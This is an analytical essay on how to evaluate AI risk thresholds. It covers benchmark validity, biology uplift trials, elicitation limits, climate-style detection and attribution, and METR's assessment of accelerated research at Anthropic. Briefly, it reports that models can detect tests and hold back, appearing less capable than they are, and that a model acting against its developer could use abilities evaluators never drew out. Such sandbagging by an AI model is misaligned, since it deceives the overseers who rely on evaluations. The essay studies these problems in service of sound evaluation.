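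Even a precise score can mislead if the test measures a different ability from the one the threshold is about. Psychologists call this a problem of validity. Most current benchmarks make models look more useful than they would be in practice, because the tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a computer can check. METR found that models did substantially worse when graders judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

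Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee, though two of them held the top places on Epoch's capabilities index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the gap using data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own employees gave to AI models. Naam is an author and investor who thinks that influential AI forecasts are far too aggressive. Faisal gives the resulting horizons, at 80% reliability, as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam estimated these longer horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The tasks employees give to AI models also aren't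 a representative sample of their work. Even if these problems exaggerated the gap threefold, it would still be more than tenfold.

METR's new tests included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Faisal adds, however, that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR had too few such tasks to estimate the pace of improvement well.

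These results matter for the thresholds for automated AI research because a researcher has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, and a coding test doesn't measure that. One reason to expect the gap to persist is that developers get large gains from reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Those tasks are also the easiest to score, so tests made up of them will tend to show the fastest progress.

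For some dangers, evaluations instead understate the risk. A model that succeeds in only 5% of its attempts to break into a computer system scores poorly on a benchmark. But an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts and needs only one to work would succeed about 92% of the time. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a real setting may allow approaches that the evaluators never thought to test.

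Models can also often detect when they are being tested, a problem that the UK's AI Security Institute discusses in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that holds back in a test will look less capable than it is.

### Uplift trials

The thresholds for biological weapons concern how much a model helps people, so the closest thing to a direct test is an experiment on people, called an uplift trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. If participants chose for themselves, those who used AI might be more skilled or determined than the rest, and researchers could mistake that difference for an effect of the model.

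*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

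The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI having cut the chance of success by about three quarters or having multiplied it by more than two and a half.

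The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and forecasters with strong records had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as it had.

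Other results leaned in favor of the AI group. In that group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They take this as evidence that the average uplift was modest and probably no more than 2.6-fold. That seems a fair reading, but they chose this analysis after low success rates had weakened the planned one, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

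Even a narrower interval might not have settled whether the models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's threshold requires that a model "significantly" help people with basic training, but the policy gives no number for this. Readers could disagree about whether doubling a 6.6% success rate is significant, since most people would still fail.

The trial also probably understates how much the models could help. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Someone who had learned to use the models well might have gained more. In other ways, the conditions were easier than an amateur would face, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and its materials and simplified some of the work. These advantages applied to both groups,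 so they probably affected the overall success rate more than the difference between the groups.

The trial had also mostly tested models that were out of date by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. Participants gained access to GPT-5 only on August 7, 2025, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only on August 18, four days before the trial ended. By publication, Claude Opus 4.6 was available, with a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, five times GPT-5's. Software tasks are a poor guide to laboratory work, but readers in 2026 wanted to know about the new models. A trial four times the size would probably have taken even longer.

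Some researchers have tried to save time by leaving out the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study done entirely on computers. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks, usually one each. This is cheaper than running a laboratory, but the groups are small, and several of the tests are exams that give little evidence of whether an amateur could do the bench work.

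A quick trial can be much more realistic for AI research, because the work happens on a computer anyway. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the newer model's gain over the older one, and the total uplift also depends on how much Opus 4.6 helped compared with no AI. The trial was also a pilot with a single task whose goal was easy to measure, so it doesn't show how much the models help with deciding what to research.

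### Whether a failed test can show that a model lacks an ability

Barnett and Thiergart argue that an evaluation can put a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper bound. If a model breaks into a test system by legitimate means, it clearly has that ability. If it fails, the evaluators know only that it failed with the tools, prompts and time they gave it. They have no principled way to tell whether someone else could get better performance from it.

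Collecting more data doesn't show what a model could do with better elicitation. If a model fails all 50 tasks in a test, its true success rate is probably below 6%, but only on similar tasks with the same elicitation. With enough tasks, the first evaluation of GPT-4 Turbo could have produced a very narrow, statistically correct interval around 5%, and people would still have been badly wrong about what the model could do with better scaffolding.

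The argument also casts doubt on early-warning thresholds, which work only if a model acquires some measurable lesser ability well before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart see no guarantee of that. The two abilities might appear together, or a model might gain both between scheduled evaluations. A better scaffold could also unlock both at once in a model that had already passed its tests.

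They allow a partial exception for misuse, where evaluators only need to be better at drawing out a model's abilities than the people who might abuse it, rather than find everything it could do. That is realistic against amateurs, especially if the evaluators can use a version of the model without safety training or train it further on the dangerous task. It is much less realistic against a well-funded state, and the advantage disappears if attackers steal the model's weights. The exception also doesn't cover a model that acts against its developer's wishes, since it might use abilities that no human had drawn out.

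The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that people rarely rely on a single test. In 2025, the confidence interval for METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon extended beyond 20 hours, because the test had too few long tasks to rule that out. But METR's staff had also used the model and seen how it did on other work, and they said they would be surprised if its true horizon were that long. This evidence wasn't proof, but it made a 20-hour horizon much less plausible than the interval alone suggested.

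Combining several pieces of evidence reduces uncertainty less when they share the same errors. Suppose evaluators start with a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, then run three tests, each of which gives a result that is three times as likely if the model has not crossed it. If the tests' errors are independent, the odds of a crossing fall from 1:4 to 1:108, a chance of less than 1%. But if all three tests used the same poor scaffold, the second and third may add almost nothing, which would leave the chance at about 8%.

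Weak elicitation is an error that many tests can share, so Barnett and Thiergart's objection remains strong when one team runs every test in the same way. It is weaker when separate teams use different methods to elicit the model's abilities, or when the evidence includes the model's performance in ordinary use.

It also helps to choose a test whose known errors would push the result the other way. Written biology exams overstate models' abilities, so failing them was informative, but passing them, as Claude models began to do, is not. The laboratory trial probably understated how much AI could help, so a large benefit would have been good evidence of high risk, but no clear benefit appeared, and that result was uninformative too. A larger trial with current models, in which specialists coached the novices in using AI, would be more likely to overstate the benefit to an amateur working alone.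 If the novices still gained little, that would be much stronger evidence that the models had not reached the threshold.

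## How climate science detects a change and identifies its cause

The thresholds for automated AI research require evidence that progress has sped up and that AI helped cause the speedup. Even a perfect test of a single model provides neither. Climate scientists face the same two problems with global warming and treat them separately, as detection and attribution.

### Detecting a change

To detect a change, scientists need to know how much global temperature fluctuates on its own as the oceans and atmosphere exchange heat. The thermometer record is a poor guide to this internal variability because it is short and already contains the effects of greenhouse gases, volcanoes and the sun. Scientists therefore estimate it with climate models, which simulate the atmosphere and oceans using the laws of physics. In a control run, a model simulates centuries of climate with all outside influences,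 called forcings, held constant. Any warming or cooling that still occurs is the model's internal variability.

In *A new statistical approach to climate change detection and attribution*, Ribes, Zwiers and colleagues (2017) split many models' control runs, which simulate the climate without any forcing, into 60-year segments and fitted a straight line to the temperatures in each. The temperature change over a segment averaged zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 °C, so about 90% of unforced 60-year periods should warm or cool by no more than 0.13 °C. The real world warmed by about 0.65 °C between 1951 and 2010, which is about eight standard deviations from zero.

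This comparison is enough to detect a change, provided the models' variability is roughly right. But it doesn't show that people were responsible, because a brightening sun could also warm the planet by 0.65 K.

### Matching patterns to causes

Different causes leave different patterns. A large volcanic eruption cools the planet for a few years. Warming from greenhouse gases grows as the gases accumulate, and is stronger over land than over the oceans and strongest in the Arctic. In 1979 the climate scientist Klaus Hasselmann proposed searching for these "fingerprints" statistically, and his method, optimal fingerprinting, became standard.

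It is a form of regression, which the IPCC's *Methods Used to Detect Externally Forced Signals* (2007) writes as

y = Xa + u

- y is the list of observations, such as the average temperature of each region in each five-year period.
- X is a table with one column for each cause. The column contains the response to that cause that climate models predict, at the same places and times as the observations.
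- a is a list of scaling factors, one for each cause. A scaling factor of 1 means that the response is as large as the models predict, 0.5 means that it is half as large, and 0 means that it is absent.
- u is internal variability. Scientists usually assume that it follows a bell curve with a covariance matrix C, a table of how much each observation fluctuates and how closely the fluctuations at different places and times go together. They estimate C from control runs.

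The unknowns are the scaling factors. The usual estimate of them, generalized least squares, is

â = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y

The hat marks an estimate, ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns, and ⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing. With only one cause, and fluctuations that are unrelated from place to place, the formula reduces to

â = Σ(xᵢyᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(xᵢ²/σᵢ²)

where xᵢ is the predicted response in place i, yᵢ is the observed change and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise. The division by σᵢ² is Hasselmann's main idea, which is to give more weight to places where the noise is low, even if the signal there is weaker.

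Suppose models predict that some cause has warmed the tropics by 0.5°C and the Arctic by 1.0°C. The observed warming is 0.45°C in the tropics and 1.6°C in the Arctic, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1°C and 0.5°C respectively. Ordinary regression, which ignores the difference in noise, gives a scaling factor of 1.46, mostly because of the Arctic. Generalized least squares gives more weight to the tropics, where the signal is half as large but much larger relative to the noise. Its scaling factor is 1.00, with a standard error of 0.19 instead of 0.40.

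Noise also has patterns. El Niño, for example, warms many regions while cooling others. The full formula therefore gives the most weight to combinations of regions in which the noise largely cancels out but the signal doesn't.

Scientists then look at the confidence interval around each scaling factor, usually at the 90% level. If the whole interval lies above 0, they have detected the response to that cause. If it also includes 1, the response is consistent with the size that the models predict. If the whole interval lies between 0 and 1, the response is real but smaller than the models predict. *Improved optimal fingerprinting based on estimating equations reaffirms anthropogenic effect on global warming* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models overestimate the response to human influence in the Russian Arctic and on the Tibetan Plateau.

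### An example with two causes

Greenhouse gases warm the surface but cool the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, whereas a brighter sun warms both. Suppose models predict that greenhouse gases have warmed the surface by 0.8°C and cooled the stratosphere by 1.2°C, and that the sun has warmed each by 0.2°C. The observed changes are a warming of 0.9°C at the surface and a cooling of 1.1°C in the stratosphere. If g and s are the scaling factors for greenhouse gases and the sun, then

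0.8g + 0.2s = 0.9

−1.2g + 0.2s = −1.1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 2g = 2, so g is 1.0 and s is 0.5. If the noise is independent in the two places, with a standard deviation of 0.1°C in each, the 90% interval is 0.88 to 1.12 for greenhouse gases and −0.09 to 1.09 for the sun.

Scientists have detected greenhouse warming of the predicted size but have not detected the sun's effect, although the intervals for both include 1. The solar signal is so small compared with the noise that the observations are compatible with both the full predicted effect and no effect. An interval that includes 1 is therefore weak evidence for a predicted effect unless it also excludes 0.

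An interval that does both can still point to the wrong cause. Suppose nobody had measured the stratosphere, and a mistaken record of the sun's brightness led scientists to predict 0.9°C of solar warming at the surface. If they left greenhouse gases out of X, they would get a scaling factor of 1.0 for the sun, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.18. The sun would pass both tests, even though greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming.

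The stratosphere reveals the mistake because no change in sunlight can warm the surface while cooling the air above it. With the original predictions, the best fit using the sun alone misses the observations by 1.0°C at both the surface and the stratosphere, which is ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

For this reason, the IPCC's 2007 definition of attribution had three conditions, which Ribes and colleagues restate. The change must be detectable, consistent with the expected response to the proposed cause, and inconsistent with other physically plausible causes. The IPCC therefore asks scientists who attribute a change to people to include in X at least separate responses to natural and human causes. They can also divide these further, into responses to greenhouse gases, sulfate pollution, the sun and volcanoes. X leaves out any cause that nobody thought of, so scientists need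 a nearly complete list of possible causes to rule out the others. Physics makes such a list possible for the climate, because anything that warms the whole planet for decades has to change the flow of energy into or out of it, or move heat around within it.

None of these tests gives the probability that people caused the warming. Hannart (2017) describes a way to derive it using a theory of causation that compares what happened with what would have happened without human influence.

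### The causes of warming since 1951

Ribes and colleagues then attributed the 0.65 K of warming to its causes. They couldn't use regression because they had reduced the data to a single number, the global trend, and one equation cannot determine two scaling factors. Instead, they relied on the size of the responses that climate models predict, which regression does not use.

Some simulations included all known forcings and others only the natural ones, and the difference between them gave the human contribution. On average, the models predicted that people had warmed the planet by 0.80 K (90% range 0.39 to 1.21 K) and that the natural contribution was almost exactly zero. Ribes and colleagues then combined these predictions with the observed warming, allowing for errors in both.

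The estimated contributions to the warming were +0.67 ± 0.12 K from human influence and −0.01 ± 0.02 K from natural forcing. The human contribution can be larger than the total because other influences may have cooled the planet slightly, though the difference here is far smaller than the uncertainty. Natural forcing alone could not explain the observations, but human influence alone could, so the trend provides no evidence that the sun and volcanoes had any effect over the period.

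The calculation assumes that each model differs from the real climate about as much as the models differ from one another. If all the models shared a large error, the range of ±0.12 K would be too narrow. But the conclusion that people caused most of the warming would hold even if the range were considerably wider, because the human contribution would have to be about 0.35 K below the best estimate to be less than half the total.

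Regression can separate human influences that work in opposite directions. Li and colleagues estimate that between 1850–1900 and 2010–2020, greenhouse gases warmed the planet by 1.70–2.11°C, while aerosols, the fine particles in air pollution, cooled it by 0.42–0.89°C. A regression that used only the total human response could not have shown how much warming the aerosols offset.

### Statistical criticisms and the replies

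The method's most obvious weakness is that its estimate of the noise comes from climate models. If real internal variability is larger than in the control runs, scientists will mistake fluctuations for lasting changes. The IPCC acknowledges that models may simulate this variability poorly, particularly at small scales. The standard safeguard is a residual consistency test. After fitting the scaling factors, scientists check whether the part of the record that the fingerprints don't explain is about as variable as the control runs.

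Climate models would have to be very wrong about variability to produce a false detection of global warming. If they understated the variability of 60-year temperature trends by a factor of three, the true standard deviation would be 0.24 K, and the observed warming would still be 2.7 standard deviations from zero. The same error could produce a false detection in a single region or for a weak cause, because the signal there is fainter.

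#### Intervals that are too narrow

Scientists have too few control runs to estimate the noise well. In their global analysis, Li and colleagues had 696 observations, so they had to estimate a covariance matrix with about 240,000 different entries from only 181 control segments. Statisticians can produce a usable matrix from so little data, but the generalized least squares formula treats that matrix as exact. The confidence intervals therefore tend to be too narrow, and the estimate is no longer optimal, so Li and colleagues call the name "optimal" a misnomer.

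They repeated the analysis with a newer method that allows for this problem. The older method had given narrower intervals throughout and suggested that the effect of natural forcing, a weak cause, was detectable. With the newer method, it was not. Human influence, a strong cause, remained clearly detectable, with an interval that included 1, and accounted for 1.01–1.25°C of warming, compared with an observed 1.21°C. Li and colleagues point out that one set of real data cannot show which intervals are more accurate, so they use simulations in which the right answer was known.

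Because the smaller patterns of noise are hard to estimate, scientists often keep only the ten or so largest and discard everything else in the data. Hannart (2019), in *An improved projection of climate observations for detection and attribution*, points out that this reverses Hasselmann's idea, since the largest patterns are by definition the noisiest. In Hannart's example, keeping the top 20 of 275 patterns retained 8% of the human signal and 55% of the noise, which reduced the signal-to-noise ratio to a seventh of its value in the full data. Discarding those 20 patterns and keeping the rest would have doubled the full-data ratio. This shortcut is less worrying than intervals that are too narrow, because it mainly makes real signals harder to find.

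#### McKitrick's critique

In 2021 the economist Ross McKitrick criticized the use of control runs, which simulate the climate before industrialization, for hypothesis tests in optimal fingerprinting. Cummins, Stephenson and Stott (2022), in *Could detection and attribution of climate change trends be spurious regression?*, cite the critique and accept part of the concern. Nobody can check a control run against observations of the preindustrial climate.

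They respond with a method that doesn't need control runs. They add the previous year's temperatures to the regression, which stops one year's error from carrying over into the next, and then estimate the uncertainty from the errors that remain. Using 13 climate models in turn, they attribute 0.93 to 1.47°C of warming between 1880–1899 and 2005–2014 to greenhouse gases. Total warming was about 1.0°C. With 12 of the 13 models, the warming attributed to greenhouse gases exceeds that total, as one would expect if pollution had a cooling effect.

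So the main conclusion does not depend on control runs, though it still depends on climate models for the fingerprints. Cummins and colleagues also say their method needs further testing on simulated data before anyone can properly compare its results with the IPCC's.

#### Spurious regression

Cummins and colleagues tested a more basic objection, that a fingerprint might fit the temperature record only because observed and simulated temperatures both drift upward. Two unrelated series that wander over time can appear closely related. The simplest such series is a random walk, in which each value equals the last one plus a random step. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed that regressing one random walk on another, unrelated one often produces a statistically significant result.

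This objection does not apply to detection, because scientists calculate its error rate on the assumption that there has been no climate change and therefore no trend. It does apply to attribution, which is reliable only if the series are cointegrated, meaning that some weighted combination of them keeps returning to a fixed level instead of drifting away.

Cummins and colleagues proved that cointegration follows from two standard assumptions: the effects of different forcings add together, and the models have the timing of each forcing right. They then tested for cointegration by regressing observed global temperature from 1880 to 2014 on each model's output and checking whether the errors wandered. All 13 models gave test statistics between −6.36 and −8.45, below the −4.40 threshold for ruling out wandering at the 1% level.

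They conclude that attribution is "very likely not spurious regression", at least for global average temperature, the only quantity they tested. This strongly answers the objection about wandering series, but scientists still need to look for rival causes. If an unknown influence had grown in exact proportion to greenhouse gases, the series would still be cointegrated, and scientists would attribute the warming it caused to the gases.

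### The dispute over whether warming has accelerated

Scientists long ago detected the warming of the past century, but they disagree about whether it has recently sped up. A change in the rate is a much smaller signal than the warming itself, and scientists have only a few years of relevant data.

Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, searched four temperature records that ran to 2023 for changepoints, dates at which the slope of the trend changes. They found one around 1970 (or in 1963, with a version of the method that allows sudden jumps) and none since. In one record, the largest apparent change came in 2012, when the rate of warming rose 53%, from 0.19 to 0.29°C per decade. The new rate would have needed to reach 0.39°C per decade, more than double the old one, for the change to be statistically significant.

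The requirement is so high for two reasons. First, warm years tend to follow warm years, so ten years of data contain less information than ten independent measurements. When Beaulieu and colleagues ignored this, they found several apparent changes after 1970, including a speedup in 2012. Second, they didn't know the date of a change in advance, and people who search 50 years of data for a change will usually find a date that looks like one, even if none occurred.

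Beaulieu and colleagues calculated how much the warming rate would have to change for their test to detect it. If the change began in 2010, the rate would need to have risen by 84% to be detectable in 2024, by 58% in 2030 and by 39% in 2040. A 35% increase would remain undetectable until about 2035. Skeptical Science's *The great acceleration debate* objects that the increase needed in 2024 was well above what anyone expected. This is a fair criticism of reading the result as evidence of steady warming, but Beaulieu and colleagues acknowledge that a real change may have been too small or too recent to detect.

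#### Removing known sources of noise

Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, reduced the noise in the temperature data instead of waiting for more data. They estimated how strongly temperature responds to El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar variation, each with a delay of some months, and subtracted those effects. Confidence that warming had accelerated was below 95% in the unadjusted data, even with 2024 included, but exceeded 98% in all five temperature records after the adjustment. A changepoint test dated the start of the acceleration to 2013 or early 2014.

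The result therefore depends on the adjustment. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the adjustment credible but imperfect, and points out that Foster and Rahmstorf's tests don't include its uncertainty. If the adjustment removed too little of El Niño's warming in 2023 and 2024, some of that temporary warming would look like acceleration. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge this possibility. Without those two years, acceleration reached 95% confidence in only two of the five records.

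Grant Foster replied in the comments that estimates of the current rate range from 0.24 to 0.30°C per decade, and that nobody he knows still thinks the earlier rate of slightly under 0.2 holds. His reply doesn't answer Lenssen's point about the tests, but it suggests that the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much warming has sped up. Reschenhofer (2026), in *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming ...*, also thinks warming is accelerating, but gives another reason for caution. Researchers who test for acceleration have already seen earlier studies of nearly the same data, so their choices of method are not independent of the answer. Each variable they add to remove noise gives them more such choices.

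#### When the acceleration became detectable

Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, explains much of the disagreement by asking when the evidence first became strong enough. He started with data from 1970 to 1990 and repeated the test after adding each new month of data, up to the end of 2025. Because these 432 tests created many chances for a false alarm, he raised the standard of evidence so that the chance of any false alarm across the whole series was 5%.

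His main test, adjusted for El Niño and the sun, first detected acceleration in July 2023 in the American NOAA record, in September 2023 in NASA's and in July 2024 in the European ERA5 record. By the end of 2025, it had detected none in the other two records. Without the correction for repeated testing, those three dates would have been six to seven and a half years earlier. The corrected test never detected acceleration in any record without the adjustments for El Niño and the sun.

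Beaulieu and colleagues used unadjusted data to 2023, so they were very unlikely to find an acceleration even if one had begun. If Foster and Rahmstorf are right that it began in 2013 or 2014, detection took about a decade in the most favorable record, even after scientists had removed much of the noise.

The correction is right for anyone who checks a series every month and plans to announce a change as soon as the test is positive. It is severe for someone who tests only once. In a single test of all the data to 2025, Vera-Valdés found significant acceleration in all five records.

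He also shows that a changepoint test will pick out a date even if warming sped up gradually and nothing special happened then, so the date may mean very little. The choice of curve also affects the estimate of the current rate. Foster and Rahmstorf get 0.34–0.42°C per decade if they assume the rate jumped at a changepoint, and 0.25–0.29°C if they assume it rose steadily. The evidence that warming has sped up is therefore considerably better than the evidence of when or by how much.

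Looking at regions separately might give an earlier warning. Bugajski, Pedersen and Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming*, divided the world into 2,592 cells and estimated the probability that warming was accelerating in each. The probability exceeded 90% in 13.6% of cells when the data covered 1970 to 1990, and in 39.7% when the data extended to the present. They argue that a global average delays detection by mixing regions where warming has begun to accelerate with regions where it hasn't.

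However, the early figure is weak evidence, because roughly 10% of cells would pass a 90% threshold by chance even if warming were not accelerating anywhere. Bugajski and colleagues also treat each year's fluctuation as independent of the last. When Beaulieu and colleagues tried the same simplification on the global record, it produced false changepoints. The later figure is probably too high to be due to chance alone, but it comes from a period when acceleration was becoming detectable globally anyway.

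#### The cause of the acceleration

Foster and Rahmstorf did not try to identify the cause of the acceleration. They say the leading hypothesis is that warming sped up because countries cut air pollution that had been hiding part of the greenhouse warming. The combined heating effect of all human influences grew by about 0.4 watts per square meter per decade in the 2000s and by 0.6 in the 2010s, mainly because of these cuts, but how much they affected temperature remains uncertain. Lenssen mentions another possibility, that warming has set off feedbacks that cause more warming.

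Future warming depends on which explanation is right. An acceleration caused by cleaner air should fade once most of the pollution is gone, whereas one caused by feedbacks could continue or grow. The temperature record up to 2025 might look much the same in either case, so scientists who agree that warming has accelerated can still disagree about how fast the planet will be warming in 2040.

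## Detection and attribution applied to AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated AI research poses both a detection problem and an attribution problem. For the threshold to be crossed under the current policy, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, and it must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation rather than to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. METR studied both problems from inside the company and published its assessment on November 5, 2026.

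### METR's assessment

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

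The scores covered unreleased models as well as public ones. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put it on the same timeline as the public models. METR relied on Anthropic's records for these models and did not test them itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without saying that the finding covered only well-specified tasks. Models could be improving much more slowly at work that has no clear answer.

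This conclusion also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The main published measurement comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's time horizons also give an acceleration factor of 1.9, but they don't independently confirm a doubling at Anthropic because they cover several developers and use a baseline that starts in 2019.

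### Whether progress has sped up

The AECI interval lies well above a factor of 1, the value for no acceleration. It includes 2, so the rate may or may not have doubled. If we treat the interval as a rough spread of plausible values, the chance that the true factor is at least 2 is about 40%.

But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Even if every score were exact, a developer would still have good and bad years, because some research ideas work better than expected and some expensive training runs do worse. This variation is the internal variability of AI progress. Climate scientists would want to know how large it is before claiming to have detected a change, but nobody has a good estimate of it for AI.

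The interval also does not account for how the date was chosen. Beaulieu and colleagues had to set a high standard for detecting a change in global warming because they did not know in advance when it might have happened. Anyone who splits the AI record at October 2025 after seeing the curve bend there has the same problem.

Successive models are related too, much as warm years tend to follow warm years. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and noticed that two unreleased models share dates with public ones, probably because Anthropic built each pair from the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, so the second model adds little information about the trend.

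#### A jump or a lasting change

A single large improvement could produce a factor of 1.9 without a lasting change in the rate. On METR's graph the recent trend is about 29 points a year, so a factor of 1.9 implies an earlier trend of about 15. If Anthropic had made a one-time gain of 14 points and otherwise continued at 15 points a year, it would have gained 29 points that year but only 15 the next.

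Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Claude Mythos. Adding the recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible, but did not rule out a mixture of the two. dprkay found that the scores also fit a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one.

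#### Other ways to analyze the scores

Under other analysis choices, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. This assumption affects how much progress a ten-point gain represents at the top of the scale, where the recent models are. Few tasks remain there to test the assumption because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

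When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons for the gap:

- The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results. The older models would then have been better than their scores suggested, and 1.9 would exaggerate how much progress has sped up.
- Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In that case, competitors' high scores could make the benchmarks look easier than they are, so that Anthropic got too little credit for solving them. The figure of 1.4 would then be too low.

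Scores on new tasks that no developer had trained for would help decide between these explanations. For now, the evidence that Anthropic has sped up is fairly good, since every estimate METR reports is above 1. The evidence that it has doubled its rate is much weaker, at least in what METR could publish.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for giving AI such a large share are redacted, so outsiders have much less evidence than METR had for assessing the rival explanations.

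#### Computing power

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model, did not cause the acceleration. As Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report*, progress sped up but growth in training compute did not. Anthropic still used more compute each year, but if compute triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, it adds about the same amount of progress every year. That helps explain why models keep improving, but not why they have started to improve faster.

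METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out faster growth in the compute researchers use to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments.

Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labor and experiment compute both double, progress also doubles, because the extra labor multiplies it by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of the increase, and some of that labor may come from new employees instead of AI. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share is below 50%.

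This is a serious objection, but it relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and figures for experiment compute would be better evidence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check might have shown whether capabilities researchers had received a larger share.

It is also unclear whether "attributable" includes indirect effects. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI was an indirect cause of the resulting progress. Climate scientists count such effects. Warmer air holds more water vapor, which is a greenhouse gas, and they attribute the extra warming to whatever first warmed the air. Anthropic's policy seems to exclude them, since it lists increased compute as an alternative to automation, but it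 doesn't discuss compute that the company bought because of automation.

#### A late arrival of reasoning training

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread to which the pseudonymous writer has since added, offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to have sped up research at all. OpenAI's progress on the public Epoch index roughly doubled in pace in mid-to-late 2024. This was around the time it introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models show no speedup in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later.

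Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. It fitted several curves to past results and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration across the field, driven by reasoning models.

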